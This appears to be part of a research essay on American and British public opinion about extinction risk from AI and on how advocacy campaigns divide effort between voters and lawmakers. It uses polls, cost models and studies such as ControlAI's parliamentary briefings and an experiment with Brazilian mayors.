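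YouGov's polls don't establish that the warnings opened the gap between April and September, because the 17-point gap is between liberals and conservatives, while the April gap is between Democrats and Republicans. Many Democrats are moderates, so liberals could have been much more worried than Democrats as a whole in April. The September question about "very serious" risks is not a fair comparison either, because respondents may have been thinking of jobs or electricity prices. The split over AI in general came before Coxon's post, and the split over extinction may have too. Publishing the April answers by ideology would largely settle whether it did.

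If elite cues caused the split, people should have been copying the leaders of their own side, and those leaders do seem to have differed. The Trump administration has wanted to beat China in a race to develop AI, and the two officials who responded most prominently in September attacked the warning or the company it came from. The politicians who called for limits were mostly on the left, including Sanders and the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until mandatory safeguards were in place, as Common Dreams reported.

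Republican voters have also heard concerns about AI from their own side. Tech Brew (2025) described a growing split between populist Republicans and the party's allies in Silicon Valley, and 99 senators voted that summer against a moratorium that would have limited states' ability to regulate AI. Cruz, a prominent conservative, was one of the first senators to call the risk frightening. The April poll also fits poorly with a strong version of the cue theory. Republicans had by then spent more than a year under a president who favoured rapid development, yet 48% were concerned that AI would end the human race.

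The Rutgers figures could have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve cues about AI. People tend to trust institutions more when their own party is in power, and Trump returned to office between the two surveys. Democrats who doubt that AI will act in the public interest might mainly doubt the people now overseeing it. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by checking whether the gap is widest among people who follow politics closely, as Zaller's model predicts, and whether it shrinks when a Democrat becomes president.

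The parties still mostly agree on what to do. In the August survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. Lambert worried that the September episode would destroy this middle ground, because people who favour rapid development would dismiss every safety concern as mass delusion. Participants in the 2013 *MIRI strategy* thread had feared a similar backlash. There is no clear sign of a backlash yet, since conservatives were about as concerned about extinction in 2026 as in 2023, but one could take longer than a few weeks to appear.

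### From belief to priority and action

Before the warnings, many Americans who thought AI would probably destroy humanity did not treat it as a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, an online magazine, between 29 May and 3 June. It found that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely and did not name AI.

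This leaves only about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and made AI a priority. About 7% of the people who expected extinction made AI a priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else. The figures are rounded, so the true difference could be somewhat larger, but expecting extinction seems to have made people scarcely more likely to prioritize AI. Most of the voters who made AI a priority apparently did so for other reasons, which fits Trippenbach and colleagues' finding that people responded more to messages about jobs and children.

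"Don't care" is a harsh description. People have to pay this month's rent whatever they think about superintelligence, and with only two choices, the cost of living can easily displace everything else. Others may have thought extinction was likely only in several centuries, or that voting couldn't prevent it. Research on fear appeals suggests that frightening people is less likely to make them act if they aren't offered an effective response. Some respondents may also have answered a question about extinction that they had never considered before and did not think about afterwards.

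The June result is a good baseline for detecting a large change in priorities. If the warnings doubled the share of voters who rank AI in their top two issues, from 6% to 12%, surveys of a few hundred people before and after would have a good chance of detecting it. But nobody seems to have published a repeat of the question since September. Without one, we can't tell from Quinnipiac's 73% whether AI became any more important to voters.

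Most of the public support for regulating AI predated the September warnings, though the warnings may have made it stronger or more urgent. In April, 75% of Americans told YouGov they wanted more regulation of AI. Over the summer, Engagious' focus groups supported specific measures, such as tighter export controls on AI chips and letting states pass their own safety laws. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

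Politicians reacted too quickly for public pressure to have forced them to. Cruz, Sanders and others responded within about 48 hours, roughly a week before the first polls appeared, and Sanders arranged a briefing for senators on AI's dangers. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. These politicians may have been responding to the attention, to worried constituents or to the researchers themselves. If they were responding to the researchers, Coxon's most important readers may have been a few dozen legislators, much as the most important viewer of *The Day After* may have been Reagan. But politicians can make a statement or introduce a bill with little effort or risk, so whether Congress passes anything is a better test of the warnings' influence.

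There is even less evidence about what ordinary people did. No comparison of the numbers of protesters, donations or letters to representatives before and after 8 September seems to be available. It would be more informative than another poll question about concern.

The midterm elections took place on 3 November, eight weeks after Coxon's post, and there is no good evidence so far that the warnings changed how anyone voted. The results alone could not show whether they did. A candidate who promised to restrict AI might have won because of electricity prices or a local data centre, or because the district always votes for that party. Researchers would need to ask voters which issues decided their vote and, if they mention AI, what worried them about it.

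## Dividing effort between individuals, the public and decision-makers

A campaign with a limited budget has to choose between conversations, mass media and meetings with powerful people before anyone knows how well each works. A simple cost model shows which unknowns matter most, though it can't settle the choice.

### The cost of one lasting change

The number of lasting changes of mind that a dollar buys is

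share of people changed × share of that change that lasts ÷ cost per person reached.

In an invented example, a conversation costs $30 and changes 5% of people, and 60% of the change lasts. Each lasting change then costs $30 / (0.05 × 0.60) = $1,000.

Suppose an advertisement costs 3 cents per viewer and only 20% of its effect lasts. To match the conversation, it needs to change the minds of 0.015% of its viewers, or about one in 6,700 (0.001 × 0.03 / 0.20 = 0.00015). If 40% of people were already concerned, an experiment would need about 170 million people in each of its two groups, roughly the population of the United States in total, to have a good chance of detecting this effect.

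An advertisement that shows no effect in any experiment could therefore be better value for money than a conversation that clearly works. It could also have no effect at all, and the people running the campaign would never find out.

The next table replaces some of the invented figures with published ones. The effects come from research on politics, because nobody has measured lasting effects on views of AI risk this carefully.

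| Method | Cost per person | Lasting effect (points) | Cost per lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing late in a general election | $30 | 0.58 | $5,200 |
| Canvassing with stories about immigrants | $30 | 4 | $750 |
| 30-second political advertisement | 6.25 cents | 0.14 | $45 |
| Chatbot, visitors who clicked an advertisement | $1.20 | 1.9 | $63 |
| Chatbot, paid participants | $4.70 | 1.9 | $250 |

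The $30 for canvassing is still a guess, and the first row generously assumes that the whole effect lasts. The advertising price follows from Abramovitch and Chen's estimate that a dollar buys about eight minutes of viewing. The advertising effect is Coppock and colleagues' 0.7 points, and the calculation assumes that 20% of it lasts, which is an invented figure. For the chatbot's visitors, the calculation assumes that showing someone an advertisement costs 3 cents, that 5% click (the rate the AI Safety and Governance Fund reports), and that half of those have a proper conversation. The last row assumes that a campaign pays people to chat for nine minutes at the rate Wilson paid for three-minute surveys. The chatbot's 1.9 points are an average movement on a 100-point scale, so treating them as 1.9% of people is only approximate.

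Advertising looks about 17 times cheaper per lasting change of mind than the better kind of canvassing, but this comparison depends mainly on the share of viewers who change their minds, which experiments can't measure precisely enough. Coppock and colleagues could not rule out an effect of zero, or one as large as 2.1 points. A lasting change would cost $15 if the effect were 2.1 points, but advertising would produce no lasting changes if it were zero. Errors in the other inputs matter much less, since doubling the price of advertising only doubles the cost per lasting change. Advertising needs to move only 0.04% of viewers to match canvassing's $750 per lasting change, and Coppock and colleagues' 34,000 participants were far too few to distinguish that effect from zero.

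The cost-effectiveness of chatbots depends more on whether people have to be paid to use them. The software costs little to run, but paying users quadruples the cost per lasting change.

### People who matter more than others

The model gives every changed mind equal weight, though a prime minister can do more about AI than most people can. A campaign that can persuade ordinary people for $1,000 each should be willing to spend $100,000 to persuade one person who can do more than 100 of them. Even Muehlhauser's pessimistic guess that 100,000 pamphlets would yield five useful people implies a cost of $10,000 per useful person, if a pamphlet costs 50 cents. That would be a low price for gaining a good researcher but a high one for gaining someone who signs a petition.

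This is the best argument for one-on-one outreach. A conversation costs far more per person than an advertisement, so conversations make the most sense with people whose decisions affect many others. A campaign can also identify those people by name, which it can't do for the one viewer in 6,700.

Nobody knows how much weight to give each person when dividing effort. A British member of Parliament (MP) represents roughly 70,000 voters, but an MP who ignores the party's instructions may have less effect than a minister's unelected adviser, and possibly none.

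### Whether people pass the message on

People also talk to each other, so a message can affect people who never received it. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and two colleagues followed about 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign. They had expected radio and newspapers to change votes, but few votes changed. Voters mentioned conversations as an influence more often than they mentioned radio or newspapers.

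Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed the explanation in their 1955 book *Personal Influence*, based on interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. In their theory, the two-step flow of communication, ideas pass from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow a subject closely and pass the ideas on to their friends and families. These leaders were mostly ordinary people, and a woman who led on one subject, such as fashion, did not necessarily lead on another, such as politics.

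The original evidence relied on people's accounts of what had influenced them, and Graham and Coppock's experiments give good reason to distrust such accounts. Later experiments provide firmer support. In a field experiment, David Nickerson (2008) sent canvassers to American households with two voters to encourage whoever answered the door either to vote or to recycle. About 60% of the effect on voting passed to the other person in the house. In *No Need to Watch* (2018), James Druckman, Matthew Levendusky and Audrey McLain found that people who had not seen a partisan television programme changed their opinions after discussing its subject with people who had. The effect depended on whether the discussion group contained supporters of one party or both.

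Other findings count against the theory. By 1960, surveys had shown that most people learned of major news events directly from the media, so the second step is more plausible for opinions than for facts. Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds (2007) simulated how ideas spread through networks and found that large cascades usually depended more on a critical mass of easily influenced people than on a few unusually influential ones. If they are right, looking for the opinion leaders on AI may be a waste of time. Social media also carries messages directly to millions of people, although many of them see a message because someone they know shared it.

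People persuaded by either kind of outreach can go on to persuade others, so word of mouth doesn't automatically favour either kind. If each person who changes their mind persuades an average of *m* others, and each of those does the same, the total is 1 / (1 − *m*) people for every one persuaded directly. With *m* at 0.5, the total doubles. People who have heard the whole argument in conversation can probably explain it to a friend better than people who have seen an advertisement. But to close the 17-fold gap in the table by this route alone, they would each have to persuade an average of 0.94 others while the advertisement's viewers persuaded nobody, which seems too much to expect.

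### Briefing mayors in Brazil

The best experiment on informing decision-makers was about tax collection, not AI. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a convention in 2016. They randomly invited 881 of the mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited asked each municipality whether it was sending such letters.

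About 32% of municipalities in the control group were sending letters. Attending the session raised that figure by 10.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about zero to 21. Since most of the invited mayors did not attend, 100 invitations led to about four more municipalities sending letters. That is still an impressive result for a short talk and a printed summary, if the estimate is right.

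Information also spread within local governments, as tax officials ended up with more accurate beliefs about the letters even though only their mayors had been invited. This is a small example of the two-step flow in the setting that matters most to a campaign, where the person who attends the meeting relies on staff to do the work.

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues gave municipal officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the result they had seen, though about a quarter of them didn't change their estimates. They gave more weight to large studies than to small ones.

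This suggests that politicians will listen to evidence, but AI is a much harder subject. The letters were cheap and uncontroversial, a mayor could introduce them without anyone else's permission, and several randomised trials had shown that they worked. A ban on superintelligence would be expensive for powerful companies, would need other countries to cooperate, and couldn't be tested in a trial.

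### Briefing lawmakers in Britain

The campaign group ControlAI has tried something similar on AI. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes meetings with members of both houses of the British Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. Between 80% and 85% of these lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT. MPs typically have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, so hardly anyone in their offices could look into AI. Unsolicited emails worked better than García Martínez had expected, though often only after repeated reminders.

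The briefings drew on almost every other kind of outreach. García Martínez found that saying "AI poses an extinction risk" immediately put the burden of proof on an unknown campaigner, and so began with the 2023 statement and let the lawmaker read the list of signatories. Newspaper articles and opinion polls then showed that the public was interested. A campaign that spent everything on briefings would have had none of this material. Comparing the cost of each channel separately therefore understates how much they help each other.

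Face-to-face meetings also revealed doubts that a leaflet would not have revealed. One lawmaker assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. García Martínez responded by asking whether boards always prevent harm, which is easier to do in person than in print. Another common obstacle was that people had seen AI do little that impressed them. One staff member said ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and that even those were not very good.

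About one in three of the lawmakers publicly supported the campaign when asked. ControlAI (2026) later put the figure for British lawmakers at about one in two. The briefings may have improved with practice, or lawmakers approached later may have found it easier to sign once respected colleagues had. Those contacted shortly before the earlier count also had less time to decide.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that the British campaign won 125 supporters in 16 months with about three full-time policy advisers, and ranks it among the most efficient in recent British politics. By August 2026, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* web page listed more than 125 British and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters, and reported that the group had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries. The British total had grown little since the spring. One reason may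 be that ControlAI had moved from collecting supporters to arguing for a ban, a change described in its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

Three advisers working for 16 months amount to four years of work. If each cost $150,000 a year, an invented figure, each lawmaker's support cost about $4,800. This excludes colleagues who dealt with journalists, drafted laws and ran the website. ControlAI had a team of fewer than 15, and charging 15 people's time to the British campaign would raise the cost to $24,000 per lawmaker. That is an overestimate because some of them worked on other countries. Even at $24,000, the briefings compare well with a $1,000 conversation if a lawmaker's support is worth more than that of 24 ordinary people, which it surely is if the lawmaker then acts on it.

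The approach to British lawmakers had no control group, but this matters less than it would have in Brazil, because few of them would have signed a statement about extinction from AI if nobody had approached them. If Hjort and colleagues had only counted the mayors who adopted the letters after the session, they would have found around 40% and credited the session with about four times its real effect. The missing control group is a bigger problem when campaigners claim credit for speeches and bills, because the news could also have prompted those.

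### Why a signature is weaker than a vote

García Martínez warns that a lawmaker's politeness doesn't show that a meeting went well, because lawmakers rarely tell visitors that they wasted their time. Offers to make introductions, host an event or sign a statement are better evidence, though even a signed statement may not lead to a law.

| What the lawmaker does | What it costs the lawmaker |
|---|---|
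| Listens politely | Less than an hour |
| Signs a general statement | Some risk of looking foolish |
| Signs a call for a specific law | Possible disagreement with the party |
| Speaks in a debate or proposes an amendment | Time, and a public record |
| Votes against the party's instructions | Possibly a career |
| Helps pass a law that companies obey | All of the above, with many colleagues |

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A lawmaker could sign it while opposing a ban and with fairly light rules in mind. Signatures also count only supporters, whereas a vote counts opponents too and forces lawmakers to weigh a bill's benefits against its drawbacks. Even if all 125 supporters had been MPs, they would have made up less than a fifth of the 650-member House of Commons,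 and many of them sit in the House of Lords.

Events in the autumn of 2026 tested how much this support could achieve. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that ControlAI drafted a bill for the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who introduced it on 8 September. The group had published the draft the day before, so the bill was not a reaction to Coxon's resignation. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. The government refused, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Parliament gives bills from individual members little time, as Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains, so they rarely become law without the government's help.

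The campaign has still influenced what Parliament discusses. One supporter, the Welsh MP Ben Lake, secured a debate for 19 November, which *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Supporters have also begun to recruit for the campaign. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, is leading the effort through ControlAI. Opinion leaders are easier to identify in Parliament than in a town because members' names and party roles are public.

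None of this has yet produced a British law on superintelligence. A fair test of the briefings would be how many of the 125 vote for binding rules when their party tells them not to, but no such vote has taken place.

### The 2012 plan to reach AI researchers

Some campaigners have thought that the people worth persuading are those who build AI. *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* (Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, 2012) set out the Singularity Institute's plan to persuade researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The institute would talk to leading researchers, write introductory papers and short guides for them, and study scientists who had given up dangerous work. They included Joseph Rotblat, who left the project to build the atomic bomb, and Paul Berg, who joined other biologists in pausing some genetic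 research.

The biologists' pause worked because they stopped together, whereas the United States still built the bomb after Rotblat quit. Persuading one AI researcher to quit may likewise achieve little if a colleague takes over the work.

Commenters also challenged the plan's claimed success. Muehlhauser had written that a senior Google researcher, Moshe Looks, was now "quite safety conscious" and supported the institute. One commenter said Looks had recently claimed only to be aware of the institute. Another asked whether Looks had done anything to make Google's work less dangerous, which is a better test than whether he supported the institute. Muehlhauser's claim no longer appears in the post.

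Other commenters disagreed about whom to target. One wanted the institute to concentrate on a few sympathetic researchers and learn from them how to persuade the rest. Another preferred to appeal directly to the public, arguing that companies listen to customers more than to competitors. A third wondered whether public hostility would just make researchers more secretive.

By October 2013, the institute had become MIRI and made technical research its priority. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching an AI project shortly before it became dangerous and handing over results that would make it safe. He thought the builders would have to care about safety from the start. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, saw more of a trade-off. He thought building safety in from the start would take the least technical work but much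 more outreach, while better technical work would let developers add safety later.

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, also took part, and doubted that an AI containing components nobody fully understood would necessarily be dangerous. Ten years later, he signed the statement on extinction while leading one of the companies building the most capable systems. Nobody can say how much any conversation contributed to either decision. But Amodei and Altman both show that someone can take the danger seriously and build the technology anyway. Counting worried researchers is therefore a poor measure of success, and it would be better to count experiments they cancelled or safety rules they persuaded their employers to adopt.

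### Whether leaders or voters have to move first

Campaigners who favour mass outreach argue that politicians will not take on a rich industry until voters demand it. A commenter on ControlAI's *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence) said that only a strong public movement could bring about the necessary regulation. ControlAI replied that it agreed and was trying to inform both politicians and the public. Another commenter thought the plan mistook a conflict for a misunderstanding, because explaining the danger to governments and companies won't be enough if they want superintelligence for the power it promises.

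Britain offers some support for this objection. ControlAI says it has briefed the prime minister's office, and the government still rejected the ban, so a lack of information is no longer a good explanation for the refusal. This doesn't show that ministers are pursuing power, since they might think the danger is exaggerated or that a ban in one country would be useless.

The opposite argument is that voters mostly follow leaders, as Zaller's model and the Republican turn against free trade suggest. If so, a few prominent politicians could move public opinion faster than any advertising campaign. The evidence on AI is mixed. Many Republicans worried about extinction even though their president supported rapid development, but several politicians responded to Coxon's warning without waiting for polls.

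Politicians may also respond to voters' views when told what those views are. In a 2008 experiment in New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters about a spending proposal and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished, and this did not require persuading any voters. García Martínez similarly showed lawmakers a YouGov poll, commissioned with ControlAI, in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

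Support for the rule is already at 87% and the government has not introduced it, so raising support to 89% is unlikely to help. The obstacle is low salience, since few American voters made AI a priority in the summer of 2026 and politicians could ignore it with little risk. Public outreach would probably do more by getting existing supporters to write to politicians, donate or switch their vote than by winning new ones.

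Letters from voters seem to have helped a little in Britain. ControlAI reports that more than 30,000 people used its website to send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* credits such emails with winning over only about five to ten of the 125 British lawmakers who became supporters, so the briefings persuaded most of them. Letters may matter more when lawmakers have to decide how to vote, because that is when annoying constituents becomes a political risk.

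Which argument is right depends on what the campaign wants. The Brazilian mayors adopted a cheap policy that had no organised opponents. Those who couldn't run again seemed as willing to adopt it as the rest, so they were probably not responding to pressure from voters. Hearings, incident reports and funding for safety testing are closer to that kind of policy, and briefings might be enough to get them. A ban on superintelligence would cost companies a great deal and they would fight it, so politicians who support a ban will need voters who care enough to protect them.

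There is also a limit to how much money can usefully be spent on briefings. A handful of advisers could meet every willing MP within a few years, after which each extra adviser would add little. So a small campaign should probably put lawmakers first, and a large one has to spend most of its money elsewhere. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, propose spending on both decision-makers and the public, and estimate that $50 million a year would give ControlAI a real chance of securing an international ban. An earlier title put the chance at 10%, but ControlAI changed the title after a reader of its post pointed out that, according to a footnote, the probabilities came "mostly by gut feeling". A donor who thinks the chance is 1% should value the plan a tenth as much as one who thinks it is 10%, and the experiments on persuasion don't show which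 figure is closer.
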